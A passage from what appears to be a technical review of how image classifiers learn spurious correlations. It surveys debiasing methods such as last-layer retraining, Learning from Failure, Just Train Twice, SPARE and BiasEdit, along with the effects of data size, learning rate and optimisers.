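| *r* | Ordinary training | After refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| no correlation | 94.5% | not tested |
| 0.8 | 85.1% | 93.8% |
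| 0.9 | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.995 | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 77.3% |

At *r* = 0.95, the correlation lowered accuracy by 53.7 points and refitting recovered 50.8 of them, so nearly all the loss came from the last layer. At *r* = 0.995, refitting recovered 80.4 of 94.5 points, and the remaining 14 suggest that the features had also become worse. These estimates are rough and probably make the features look better than they are, since the refitted layer learned from new labels and digits are easy to decode from features learned for another purpose. Without a comparison with an untrained network, the 77.3% at *r* = 1 is not evidence that the network learned shape.

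### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko and colleagues turned the decoding test into a remedy, which they call Deep Feature Reweighting:

1. Train the whole network on the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last linear layer and freeze all the others.
3. Assemble a small set of images in which every combination of label and bias attribute is equally common. To do this, keep the whole of the smallest group and draw random samples of the same size from the others.
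4. Pass these images through the frozen layers and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
5. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to zero.
6. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The method matched that of Sagawa and colleagues, which needs group labels for the whole training set.

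Two further results show that the problem is in the last layer. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced images alone, worst-group accuracy was 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, so those images were too few to teach a network the target. The useful features must have come from the earlier training. Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the settings of that earlier training on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before they refitted the last layer, and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards. The networks therefore had similarly useful features, even though their predictions had differed widely before refitting.

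Refitting also worked when the first stage had included no minority groups, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA. The CelebA result is less surprising than it sounds, because gender cannot separate blond women from other women, so the network has to learn hair colour even when blond men are left out.

### Why new final weights help

Qiu and colleagues studied networks in which separate groups of neurons had learned the bias and the target. Refitting reduced the last-layer weights on the bias neurons relative to those on the target neurons. On balanced data, the best value of *s* is zero whatever the value of *c*, so refitting changes a conflicting sample's margin from *c* − *s* to *c*. This matters most while *s* is large and *c* is small, which explains why the gain was largest early in training, when the target features were still weak.

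A linear layer can ignore the bias attribute as long as the two attributes lie along different directions in the features, even if every neuron responds to both. The explanation therefore does not require separate neurons for each attribute, and the evidence for such neurons in image networks is weak.

Refitting might also help for some reason other than balance, since earlier work had reported gains from refitting on data as unbalanced as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this by separately varying the balance of the training and refitting data, from *r* = 0.95 to *r* = 0.5, with the amount of data fixed. Refitting gave a significant gain only when the refitting data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. Accuracy after refitting at a given balance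 was close to that of a whole network trained at the same balance.

Hill and colleagues first suspected a different cause. Training can shrink all the features of a class towards their average, which the majority group dominates, while features of unseen images stay spread out. They found little sign of this shrinkage within the usual training time and abandoned the idea. Their results seem to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' finding that refitting on the biased training data itself can help, but only Qiu and colleagues penalized the weights, and they did so heavily.

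Correlation is not the only reason a last layer favours the bias. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that the layer has an availability bias of its own. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features along direction *k*, and $v_k$ is how strongly the classifier responds to that direction after rescaling it to variance 1, the squared size of the weights, which a max-margin classifier minimises, is

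$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

To produce the same response, the last layer needs a squared weight only one twenty-fifth as large along a direction with variance 25 as along a direction with variance 1. If the hidden layers have amplified the background, the last layer can use it with smaller weights.

*Whitening* removes this advantage by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Holstege and colleagues analysed artificial data like those of Puli and colleagues, with one target input, one enlarged bias input and many noise inputs. In their setting with *r* = 0.9, the limiting formula for a whitened classifier gives the target a weight of 0.97 and the bias an effective weight of 0.02, however large the bias is in the input. The formula applies when noise inputs outnumber samples and both are numerous.

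On Waterbirds, whitening the features before fitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points, without using group labels or removing the correlation. The scale of the features therefore evidently accounts for much of the outweighing on that dataset. MultiNLI is a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and its bias attribute is the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". Whitening made no significant difference there, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple feature in their sense.

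In networks trained on ImageNet, the last layer accounts for less of the preference. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images whose texture had been replaced by style transfer. Its shape-bias score on cue-conflict images rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while a network trained entirely on such images scored 81.4%. Even allowing for the score's flaws, retraining the last layer produced only about a fifth of the change that training the whole network did.

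### How much ImageNet supplied

The networks in the Waterbirds experiments began with ImageNet weights, and ImageNet contains many birds. Their features for the target may therefore have come from pretraining rather than from training on the biased data. Kirichenko and colleagues separated these two sources in an appendix. The figures below are worst-group accuracies after refitting on balanced data.

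| Source of the features | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| the biased dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the biased dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Features from ImageNet pretraining alone came within about four points of the best result on Waterbirds. Without ImageNet pretraining, refitting reached only 53.9%, up from 6.9%. Waterbirds is therefore poor evidence that networks learn the target from biased data, because most of the target information the decoder recovered was already in the pretrained features. It does show that training at *r* = 0.95 did not erase that information.

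The bias may not have caused the failure without ImageNet. Waterbirds has fewer than 4,800 training images, perhaps too few to learn about birds from scratch even without a correlation, and the experiment includes no balanced control of the same size. The result was the opposite on CelebA, which has over 160,000 images. Training on the biased data alone produced features good enough to reach 85.0%, so the optimistic reading holds up on that dataset.

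Kirichenko and colleagues describe a follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues (2022), who compared features from ordinary training with features from methods designed to resist bias. After refitting, the ordinary features were highly competitive on several datasets. If ordinary training regularly suppressed the target, the specialised methods should have had a clear advantage.

### When retraining fails

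*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) uses a task in which the bias attribute only partly determines the label. Each image combines a digit, which is the bias attribute, with a photograph of a car, truck, cat or dog, which is the target. In training, one digit appears only with cars and cats, and another only with trucks and dogs. The digit narrows four answers to two, so the network needs the photograph only to distinguish a vehicle from an animal, not a car from a truck.

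When the test images combined digits and photographs freely, the network did little more than the training data required. It distinguished vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time but chose the exact class only 49.2% of the time. When dogs were shown with the digit for cars and cats, it classified 99% of them as cats.

Refitting the last layer raised exact accuracy to 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Given the right broad category, the refitted network picked the right one of the two classes about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89% for the comparison network. By that measure, refitting recovered about half of the ability to tell cars from trucks and cats from dogs. This may overstate what the network learned about these pairs, because features for telling cars from cats could also help tell cars from trucks. The network had developed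 good features for identifying the broad category, which the digit left open, but much weaker ones for separating the two classes within it, which the digit settled.

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, identify a different condition for failure: a target that is noisier than the bias. They analyse a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. In their data the label equals a target signal plus noise of variance $\sigma_c^2$, and during training the bias equals the label plus noise of variance $\sigma_s^2$. At test time the bias contains only noise. The predictor with the lowest training error gives the target the weight

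$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

and the bias the weight 1 − α.

The trouble comes when the hidden layer merges the two attributes into one feature in these proportions. A new last layer cannot separate them and can only rescale the mixture. To restore the target to full strength it must multiply the feature by 1/α, which also multiplies the bias noise. The squared error is then

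$$\left(1+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_s^2}\right)\times \text{the lowest possible error}$$

The error is 25% above the minimum if the target's noise variance is a quarter of the bias's, and five times the minimum if it is four times the bias's. A smaller rescaling can keep the error lower in the second case. Ye and colleagues proved that this expression bounds the error after long training when the target is less noisy than the bias, and that the error can be far above the minimum when the target is noisier.

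For images, they added noise by flipping labels, which lowers the target's predictivity. They compared refitting after training on the biased data with refitting the original ImageNet features. In their Dominoes images, training improved the result by up to 6.7 points when the vehicle was more reliable than the digit, and worsened it by up to 12 points when the vehicle was less reliable. On Waterbirds at *r* = 0.95, training improved the result by 1.8 points when all labels matched the bird, but lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% of the labels were flipped. Training already lowered the result at 6%, just past the point where the background became more reliable than the bird.

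On CelebA the rule did not hold exactly, since training still helped slightly after the target became the noisier attribute. Still, the Waterbirds loss shows that training can damage useful features a network starts with. Keeping some of them fixed prevents most of the damage. When Ye and colleagues froze features extracted from the pretrained network and trained only the rest, accuracy with 10% of labels flipped was 92.4% instead of 87.6%.

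### Correlation strength, difficulty and pretraining

Most of the disagreement between these papers comes from testing different conditions. Below *r* = 1, the conflicting samples still provide a weak but persistent training signal for the target. With thousands of images and clean labels, that signal was enough for networks to learn even cars and trucks at *r* = 0.99, and the main fault was in the last layer. Hermann and Lampinen could not decode the exclusive-or, but they used only 256 training samples and a target that was wrong 10% of the time. Standard benchmarks rarely test such conditions, because their target labels are almost always more reliable than the bias.

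At *r* = 1, the training signal for the target fades as soon as the network can classify every sample using the bias. How much of the target the network still represents depends on how hard the target is and on the network's starting weights. Sevens and nines are close enough to zeros and ones that the network represents them anyway, and ImageNet weights already encode features of birds. Neither advantage applies when a network starts from random weights and learns to classify cars and trucks shown beside a perfectly predictive digit, and in that case the target is largely missing.

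The boundary between a missing target attribute and an outweighed one is still imprecise. Results on the coloured digits at *r* = 0.995 suggest some of each, but Kirichenko and colleagues ran their digit-only baseline only on Dominoes, not on the coloured digits. An experiment could vary the aligned share and the difficulty of the target together, using an untrained network and a bias-only network as baselines at every setting. This could show where the target attribute changes from outweighed to missing.

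## Picking out bias-conflicting samples by their early loss

Several debiasing methods rely on the claim that networks learn an easy bias before the target. If this holds for a dataset, the samples with a high loss early in training should mostly be bias-conflicting, so further training can give them more weight without bias labels. These methods therefore also test the claim. Higher accuracy supports it only indirectly, because extra weight on difficult samples might help for other reasons. Checking whether the selected samples are bias-conflicting is a more direct test.

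### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues based their 2020 method, Learning from Failure, on the difference between the loss curves of aligned and conflicting samples. It trains two networks together on the same batches. The biased network is meant to learn only the bias, and the main network makes the final predictions.

The biased network uses *generalized cross-entropy*. If *p* is the probability it gives the correct label, the loss and its gradient are

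$$\mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad \nabla\,\mathrm{GCE} = p^q\,\nabla\,\mathrm{CE}$$

where CE is ordinary cross-entropy and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. With *q* = 0.7, the factor $p^q$ is 0.93 for a sample with *p* = 0.9 and 0.20 for one with *p* = 0.1, a ratio of about 4.7. The harder sample still pulls more strongly overall, because its prediction error is nine times as large, but its advantage shrinks from 9 to about 1.9.

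This matters most once the network has learned the bias. In a two-class network that uses only colour, ordinary cross-entropy stops the colour logit at 4.6 when *r* = 0.99. Repeating the calculation with the factor $p^q$ gives

$$g = \frac{1}{1-q}\log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

or about 15.3 for *q* = 0.7. If the logit got that far, the average pull on the target would be below one millionth, compared with 0.02 under ordinary cross-entropy. In practice, the biased network that Nam and colleagues trained did little better than guessing on conflicting images.

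The main network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but each sample has the weight

$$W = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{biased}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{biased}}+\mathrm{CE}_{\text{main}}}$$

The table works this out for a red zero and a red seven, using invented probabilities from early in training.

| Image | Biased network: *p*, loss | Main network: *p*, loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| red zero (aligned) | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.70, 0.36 | 0.03 |
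| red seven (conflicting) | 0.01, 4.61 | 0.30, 1.20 | 0.79 |

At *r* = 0.99, there are 99 aligned images for each conflicting one. The 99 aligned images have a total weight of 2.7 and the conflicting image has a weight of 0.79, so the main network trains roughly as if *r* were 0.77. This raises the signal left for the target, given by the two-class factor 4*r*(1 − *r*), from 4% to 70%.

Accuracy on the unbiased Coloured MNIST test set rose at every tested share of bias-aligned training images. The last column shows results for Sagawa and colleagues' method, which needs a colour label for every image.

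| *r* | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | With colour labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
| 0.98 | 62.29% | 80.48% | 76.30% |
| 0.99 | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
| 0.995 | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |

At *r* = 0.99, the main network classified 74.2% of conflicting images correctly, which implies about 72% accuracy on aligned ones. Ordinary training gets nearly all the aligned images right, so the main network lost the easy accuracy that colour provides.

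The method failed when Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy, and accuracy at *r* = 0.99 was 49.90%, no better than without debiasing. Two networks trained in nearly the same way have similar losses on every sample, so all the sample weights stay near one half. An ordinary network also learns some of the target, which lowers its loss on conflicting samples. The method therefore needed a loss function that exaggerates the natural order of learning.

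### Just Train Twice and SPARE

Just Train Twice, which Evan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on stopping early instead. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) sets out its steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for *T* steps.
2. Collect the training samples it misclassifies.
3. Repeat each of these samples λ times in the training set, and include all the others once.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged set.

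If the errors at *r* = 0.99 are exactly the 600 conflicting digits, λ = 99 makes them as numerous as the aligned ones. If *T* is too small, the list includes many aligned samples the network has not learned yet, and if *T* is too large, it misses many conflicting samples the network has already fitted.

Yang and colleagues showed in 2024 that the groups can be separated without waiting for misclassifications. In their two-class model, let *K* be the smallest size of a majority group, *k* the largest size of a minority group and *n* the number of samples. Early in training, for nearly all samples in the class labelled +1, the outputs satisfy

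$$f_{\text{majority}} \ge \rho + Ct\,(\Delta+\xi), \qquad f_{\text{minority}} \le \rho + Ct\,(-\Delta+\xi), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\lVert v_s\rVert^2(K-k)}{n}$$

apart from small error terms. Here *t* is the number of steps, *C* is a constant, ξ is noise, and ρ is the same for every sample in the class. The outputs of the two groups move apart in proportion to time, and they separate if the bias is strong and common enough to exceed the noise.

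The target does not appear in Δ because it adds the same amount to every sample in a class. The same is true in the two-weight model, where the margins of aligned and conflicting samples differ by $\eta b_s^2(2r-1)$ after one step, whatever the size of the target. With $b_c$ = 1, $b_s$ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.95, the network classifies every sample correctly, so a list of errors would be empty, but the outputs still form two clusters. Separate clusters are therefore easier to obtain than early errors, but they don't prove that the bias is harmful.

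The resulting method, SPARE, trains for one or two passes through the data and clusters the outputs within each class. It then does a full training run, drawing samples from small clusters more often. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| Balancing the classes | 62.8% | 46.1% | 33.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.1% | 81.5% | 55.8% |
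| SPARE | 91.6% | 90.3% | 76.9% |

Class balancing achieved almost nothing here, so it can't account for the gains from selecting samples.

Yang and colleagues also applied SPARE to Restricted ImageNet, nine broad categories of ImageNet photographs with no known bias. The clusters showed that the network associated green leaves with insects. After SPARE, accuracy on frogs in the minority group rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. However, that group may have had only 26 test images, since all the published frog figures are whole multiples of 1/26, and the improvement would then mean three more images classified correctly.

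### When the bias is not much easier than the target

Qiu and colleagues used the *Jaccard score* to check directly whether such methods select the right samples. The score is the number of samples in both the selected group and the true conflicting group, divided by the number in at least one of them. If a method selects 600 samples and 400 of them are among the 600 conflicting ones, the score is 400/800, or 0.5.

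Just Train Twice and SPARE identified the bias-conflicting samples well in parity data and other datasets where the bias was much simpler than the target. They did worse on two harder datasets, where the Jaccard score stayed below 0.5 at every stopping time. One used staircase functions, which a network learns term by term, with a 10-bit bias, a 14-bit target and *r* = 0.9. The other was a version of Dominoes with cats and dogs as the target, cars and trucks as the bias, and *r* = 0.95.

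Qiu and colleagues then retrained with the best selection from any stopping time, a choice that requires knowing the groups. Worst-group accuracy was still only 42% on the staircase data and 53% on the Dominoes images.

Debiasing with the selected samples could lower accuracy. On balanced staircase data, accuracy (converted from correlations) fell from 78% before debiasing to between 35% and 64% after it, across four selection methods. On the Dominoes images, it fell from 69% to between 39% and 58%. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data reached 81% on the staircase data and 78% on Dominoes, so the networks did contain useful target features. The selection methods failed because they did not find the right samples.

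These results limit the claim that networks learn the bias first to cases where the bias is far easier than the target, as it is in most of the standard constructed benchmarks. When the two are similarly hard, the network learns them together, and the groups never separate cleanly during training.

### Several shortcuts

Even an easy bias may not be the first thing a network learns. The network that Lim and colleagues trained on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds initially predicted "landbird" for every image, and it learned the background later than the true label. With the standard Waterbirds counts, always predicting "landbird" would misclassify all 1,113 waterbirds. Only 56 of these are bias-conflicting, and the errors would exclude all 184 landbirds on water, so the Jaccard score between the errors and the bias-conflicting samples would be 0.04. Clustering within each class avoids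 selecting waterbirds merely for being rare, but it cannot find the background bias before the network's output depends on the background.

The UrbanCars dataset has two deliberate biases. City cars usually appear in a city scene beside an object such as a fire hydrant, and country cars usually appear in a rural scene beside an animal. Yang and colleagues compared accuracy on images that break one or both patterns with accuracy on ordinary images.

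| Method | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, selecting after one pass | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, selecting after two passes | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| SPARE, selecting after two passes | −5.3 | −3.1 | −8.9 |

The stopping time in Just Train Twice determined which bias remained stronger. Yang and colleagues explain that the method finds too few minority samples and must repeat them many times, which strengthens any other correlation among them.

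### Training sets without conflicting samples

Nam and colleagues state that their method, Learning from Failure, assumes some conflicting samples exist, but at *r* = 1 there are none. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) trained networks on such data in *BiasEdit*. On Coloured MNIST, Learning from Failure classified 99.98% of aligned test images correctly but only 1.13% of conflicting ones. Ordinary training classified 0.56% of the conflicting images correctly.

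BiasEdit instead creates the missing bias-conflicting samples. A vision-language model lists keywords for each training image. For each class, the method considers the keywords that are more common in that class than elsewhere, excluding the class name, and picks the one that gives the most information about the class. An image-editing model then changes the bias in some copies of the images, for example by recolouring a digit, and changes the target in others. Training on both the original and edited images raised accuracy on bias-conflicting digits to 91.28%, with 96.62% on bias-aligned ones.

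The improvement was not due to extra data, because a random sample of the new set, no larger than the original, gave nearly the same average accuracy (92.7%, compared with 94.0% for the full set). The edits were less effective on photographs. On a fully biased version of Waterbirds, BiasEdit reached 58.3% accuracy on conflicting images, up from 21.7% with ordinary training.

When both attributes always match the label, the data alone can't show which one is the target. BiasEdit uses outside information, namely the name of the target and the knowledge of two pretrained models.

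### Mislabelled samples

Early in training, mislabelled samples resemble conflicting ones because both have a high loss. Suppose *r* = 0.99 and 5% of 60,000 labels are wrong. About 3,000 aligned digits then have wrong labels, and only about one in six high-loss samples is a correctly labelled conflicting digit. Giving the high-loss samples more weight would mostly train the main network on wrong labels.

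In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) used a detector of wrong labels to look for bias-conflicting samples, which resemble mislabelled ones. *Self-influence* estimates how much a sample's own loss would rise if the model had been trained without it. It is high for a mislabelled image because the other images train the model to predict a different label.

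On four biased datasets, Jung and colleagues selected as many samples as there were conflicting ones. In most cases, fewer than 25% of the selected samples were actually conflicting. They explain that a conflicting image still shares the target's features with the aligned images of its class, so a fully trained network can partly predict its label from them. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the detector worked much better early in training and got worse with more passes through the data. This supports the claimed order of learning, since the network distinguishes the two kinds of sample least before it has learned the target.

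Bias-conflicting samples are hardest to distinguish from mislabelled ones early in training, when loss best exposes them. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) analyses a two-class problem with both a spurious cue and wrong labels, and shows that selection by loss can fail to separate conflicting samples from mislabelled ones. It proposes selecting samples on which the network is uncertain, because the network still makes a confident prediction for a mislabelled image with a clear cue, but not for an image without the cue. This should help less with a red seven, whose colour is a clear cue for the wrong digit.

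Standard benchmarks test this problem poorly. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out that two-class Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds both contain wrong labels. In Coloured MNIST, however, colour depends on the labels after some have been flipped, so a classifier that relies on colour errs equally often on examples with correct and incorrect labels. Selecting its errors therefore does not raise the proportion of wrong labels. The same paper introduces a harder test, in which up to 60% of minority-group labels are wrong and all other labels are correct.

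### Dependence on a balanced validation set

Users of these methods must decide when to stop the initial training, how many samples to select and how much extra weight to give them. Researchers usually choose the settings that work best on validation images with known groups, so a method that trains without bias labels still needs them for tuning. According to Yang and colleagues, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice use such labels to tune both the selection and the final training. SPARE needs them only to choose an early pass through the data. On Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues made that choice by looking at the clusters from a few early passes instead of using labels.

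Seo and colleagues measured how much results depend on which saved version of a network is chosen. They trained networks with each method on fully biased data, then chose one version by its accuracy on held-out biased images and another by its accuracy on the conflicting test images. On Waterbirds, choosing by the conflicting images raised the accuracy of Learning from Failure on those images from 39.9% to 71.6%, but lowered its accuracy on aligned images from 83.5% to 63.6%. For SelecMix, which mixes pairs of images, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 83.7% on conflicting images but fell from 84.2% to 27.9% on aligned images. A network can therefore score well on conflicting images by reversing the bias.

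Published results are also hard to compare. Yang and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 0.0% for Learning from Failure on a five-class Coloured MNIST at *r* = 0.995, while Fazla and Hashemi list 77.0%. Their figures for ordinary class-balanced training are 0.0% and 56.6% respectively, so the experimental conditions probably differed.

One way to avoid group labels is to tune on inferred groups. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) retrains the last layer on the samples with the highest and lowest losses in each class. It chooses how many samples to use based on the worst accuracy across the inferred groups. The share of minority samples increased towards the top of the loss ranking. But if the inferred groups are wrong, tuning on them cannot reveal the mistake.

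### Separate scores for bias and target

Fazla and Hashemi proposed a method in June 2026 that needs no group labels even for validation. A single loss mixes the difficulty of the bias with that of the target, so a common bird on an unusual background can look harder than a strange bird on a common one. They train two networks to separate these difficulties:

1. Train a biased network, and after each pass set every sample's weight to exp(−loss/median loss). A sample at the median gets a weight of 0.37, and one with ten times the median loss gets 0.00005.
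2. Freeze this network and train another with the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities added to its outputs. The new network then has to supply what the bias cannot explain.
3. Average each sample's loss over the whole training of each network, giving one score for the bias and one for the target.
4. Cluster the samples by their losses in the biased network and keep those with high losses, up to a fixed quota.
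5. Fill any remaining places with low-loss samples, using the target score to choose them.
6. Train an ordinary network on the selected samples.

Fazla and Hashemi compared this selection with two others of the same size, 10% of the training data. One was random, and the other consisted of the samples with the highest EL2N scores, a standard measure of difficulty based on prediction error. The table gives worst-group accuracy. MetaShift is a collection of photographs, and UrbanCars-B is a version of UrbanCars.

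| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all samples, classes balanced | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| 10% with the highest EL2N scores | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| 10% chosen with separate scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Selecting the hardest samples worked well on Waterbirds and Coloured MNIST, but on the other two datasets it was far worse than selecting at random. High error on those two evidently did not identify a useful set of conflicting samples. The separate scores gave better results on all four datasets.

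The quota also helps because discarding aligned samples weakens the correlation, much as repeating the conflicting ones does. Waterbirds has 240 conflicting images among 4,795, so a selection of about 480 that includes all of them is half conflicting. On Coloured MNIST at *r* = 0.995, a 10% selection that includes every conflicting image would have *r* = 0.95.

The method no longer depends on choosing the right stopping time, because it uses losses from throughout training. It still depends on the biased network learning the bias before the target, since the reweighting amplifies whatever that network fits first. On the staircase data, where a network learns both together, the reweighting could amplify parts of the target along with the bias. Fazla and Hashemi did not test such a case.

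## How data, network size and training settings change the outcome

The methods that pick out bias-conflicting samples rely on ordinary training to make a network favour the bias, but how strongly it does so depends on the training settings. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, changing only the learning rate moved a ResNet-50's accuracy on one unbiased test set from 42% to 96%.

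### The amount of data

When Nam and colleagues raised *r*, they kept the size of the training set the same. Marty and colleagues fixed the correlation and varied the number of samples instead. Their theory treats learning as compression. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of *N* images to someone who already has the images. The sender can transmit a prediction rule *p*, followed by the information that the recipient needs to correct its predictions. The total number of bits is

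$$L(p) + N \times \text{average of } \left[-\log_2 p(y\mid x)\right]$$

where *L*(*p*) is the length of the rule's description. A label costs almost nothing if the rule predicts it confidently and correctly, and one bit if the rule gives it a probability of ½. The theory predicts that a network will use whichever rule makes the total shortest.

A longer rule gives a shorter total description of the data once the dataset is large enough. If a shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a colour rule but saves 0.05 bits per sample, it makes up the difference after 1,000/0.05 = 20,000 samples. The saving depends on *r*. In a two-class task where shape is always right, a colour rule needs an extra 0.81 bits per label at *r* = 0.75, 0.29 at *r* = 0.95 and 0.08 at *r* = 0.99. The shape rule then makes up its 1,000 bits after about 1,200, 3,500 and 12,400 samples, respectively.

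To estimate the length of a rule, Marty and colleagues shuffle every attribute except one and train networks on growing amounts of the shuffled data. They compare how well each network predicts the next batch of labels with how well the fully trained network does, then add up the gaps. By this measure, an attribute is simple if a network can learn it from few samples.

The experiments testing the theory used handwritten digits in two classes (0–4 and 5–9) and a fully connected network with two hidden layers. A randomisation test like that of Shah and colleagues showed which attribute a network relied on. With *r* = 0.75 for colour and no errors in the labels, networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

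In a second version, training on more data led networks to rely on a complex but unreliable cue. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of them. Colour matched the label in half of the data and was reversed in the other half, so it carried no information by itself. A column of pixels at the edge of each image held one of 100 random patterns, 50 for each half, which showed whether colour matched the label or was reversed. A network that memorised the patterns could use them with colour to predict even the flipped labels. Networks trained on a moderate number of images relied on shape, but those trained on many images relied on the patterns, which would be useless on images with new patterns.

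Across all the settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. This agreement is less surprising than it looks, because the theory measures a rule's length by how many samples the same kind of network needs to learn it, and a network can hardly rely on shape before it has seen enough images to learn shape. But the theory also trades off a rule's length against its predictivity, and noisier colours led to earlier switches, as it predicts. Real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because each of its candidate rules uses a separate set of attributes.

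### Learning rate

The learning-rate experiments cover several datasets and architectures. In nearly all of them, the researchers trained each network at a constant learning rate until it classified every training sample correctly, so the differences are not due to some networks stopping too soon. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy on the unbiased test set across the learning rates they tried. Each Double MNIST image contains two digits side by side, where the left digit is the target and the brighter right digit is the bias.

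| Dataset | *r* | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.975 | fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.975 | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.975 | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | 0.975 | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Dominoes, ten classes | 0.9 | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | ResNet-18 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
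| Parity strings | 0.9 | fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |

Raising the learning rate generally improved accuracy until training became unstable. Some of these gains are as large as those from debiasing methods, so comparing a debiasing method with ordinary training means little unless researchers also tune the learning rate for ordinary training.

In the proposed mechanism, large steps make the logits grow quickly, which makes the network more confidently wrong on conflicting samples while it still follows the bias. As the logit size *k* increases, the loss on those samples grows in proportion to *k*, while the loss on aligned samples shrinks exponentially.

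A two-class network that uses only the bias illustrates the effect. At *r* = 0.975, its best logit is 3.66, where the gradients from aligned and conflicting samples are equally strong and cancel out. If a large step raises the logit to 8, the conflicting samples supply 99% of the total gradient magnitude, so nearly all of it pushes the bias weight down. The signal for the target is then only about half as strong as at 3.66. It grows if the next large step returns the bias logit to near zero, because every sample then contributes a target gradient of magnitude ½ again, ten times the average at 3.66.

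The researchers also proved that confident mistakes produce much larger gradients in the part of a network that computes the bias than in the part that computes the target. Their proof assumes that the target part has already settled, so it is a better explanation of how a network unlearns the bias than of how it learns the target. In experiments, final accuracy was higher when conflicting samples' share of the loss reached a higher peak during training. That fits the explanation, but the learning rate also affects much else. Capping the loss on conflicting samples at a high learning rate would be a more direct test.

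On both Coloured MNIST and Double MNIST, the ratio of the losses on aligned and conflicting samples was closer to one at low learning rates. This does not support Puli and colleagues' suggestion that high learning rates help by making margins more equal. Early training seems to matter most, since cutting the learning rate tenfold after 1,000 steps preserved almost all of the benefit.

Batch size and momentum can have the same effect as the learning rate. In a separate comparison using ResNet-18 on Coloured MNIST, accuracy was 92.2% with the best learning rate, 90.3% with the best batch size and 91.2% with the best momentum. Smaller batches and higher momentum both act much like a higher learning rate, so all three results may reflect the same effect. Focal loss, which gives extra weight to samples the network classifies poorly, reached 91.8% on the same data but only 40.4% on Dominoes, where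 the best learning rate gave 47.5%.

### Optimisers

Adam, the usual optimizer for training large networks, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients move nearly as fast as weights with large ones. On the first step, Adam uses only the sign of each gradient.

In the two-weight model, equalising the updates weakens a strong bias on the first step but strengthens a faint one. After one step of gradient descent, the bias contributes $b_s^2(2r-1)/b_c^2$ times as much to the output as the target does. If the update uses only the sign of each gradient, both weights grow equally and the ratio is $b_s/b_c$. With *r* = 0.95, this lowers the ratio from 3.6 to 2 when the bias is twice as large as the target, and raises it from 0.23 to 0.5 when the bias is half as large.

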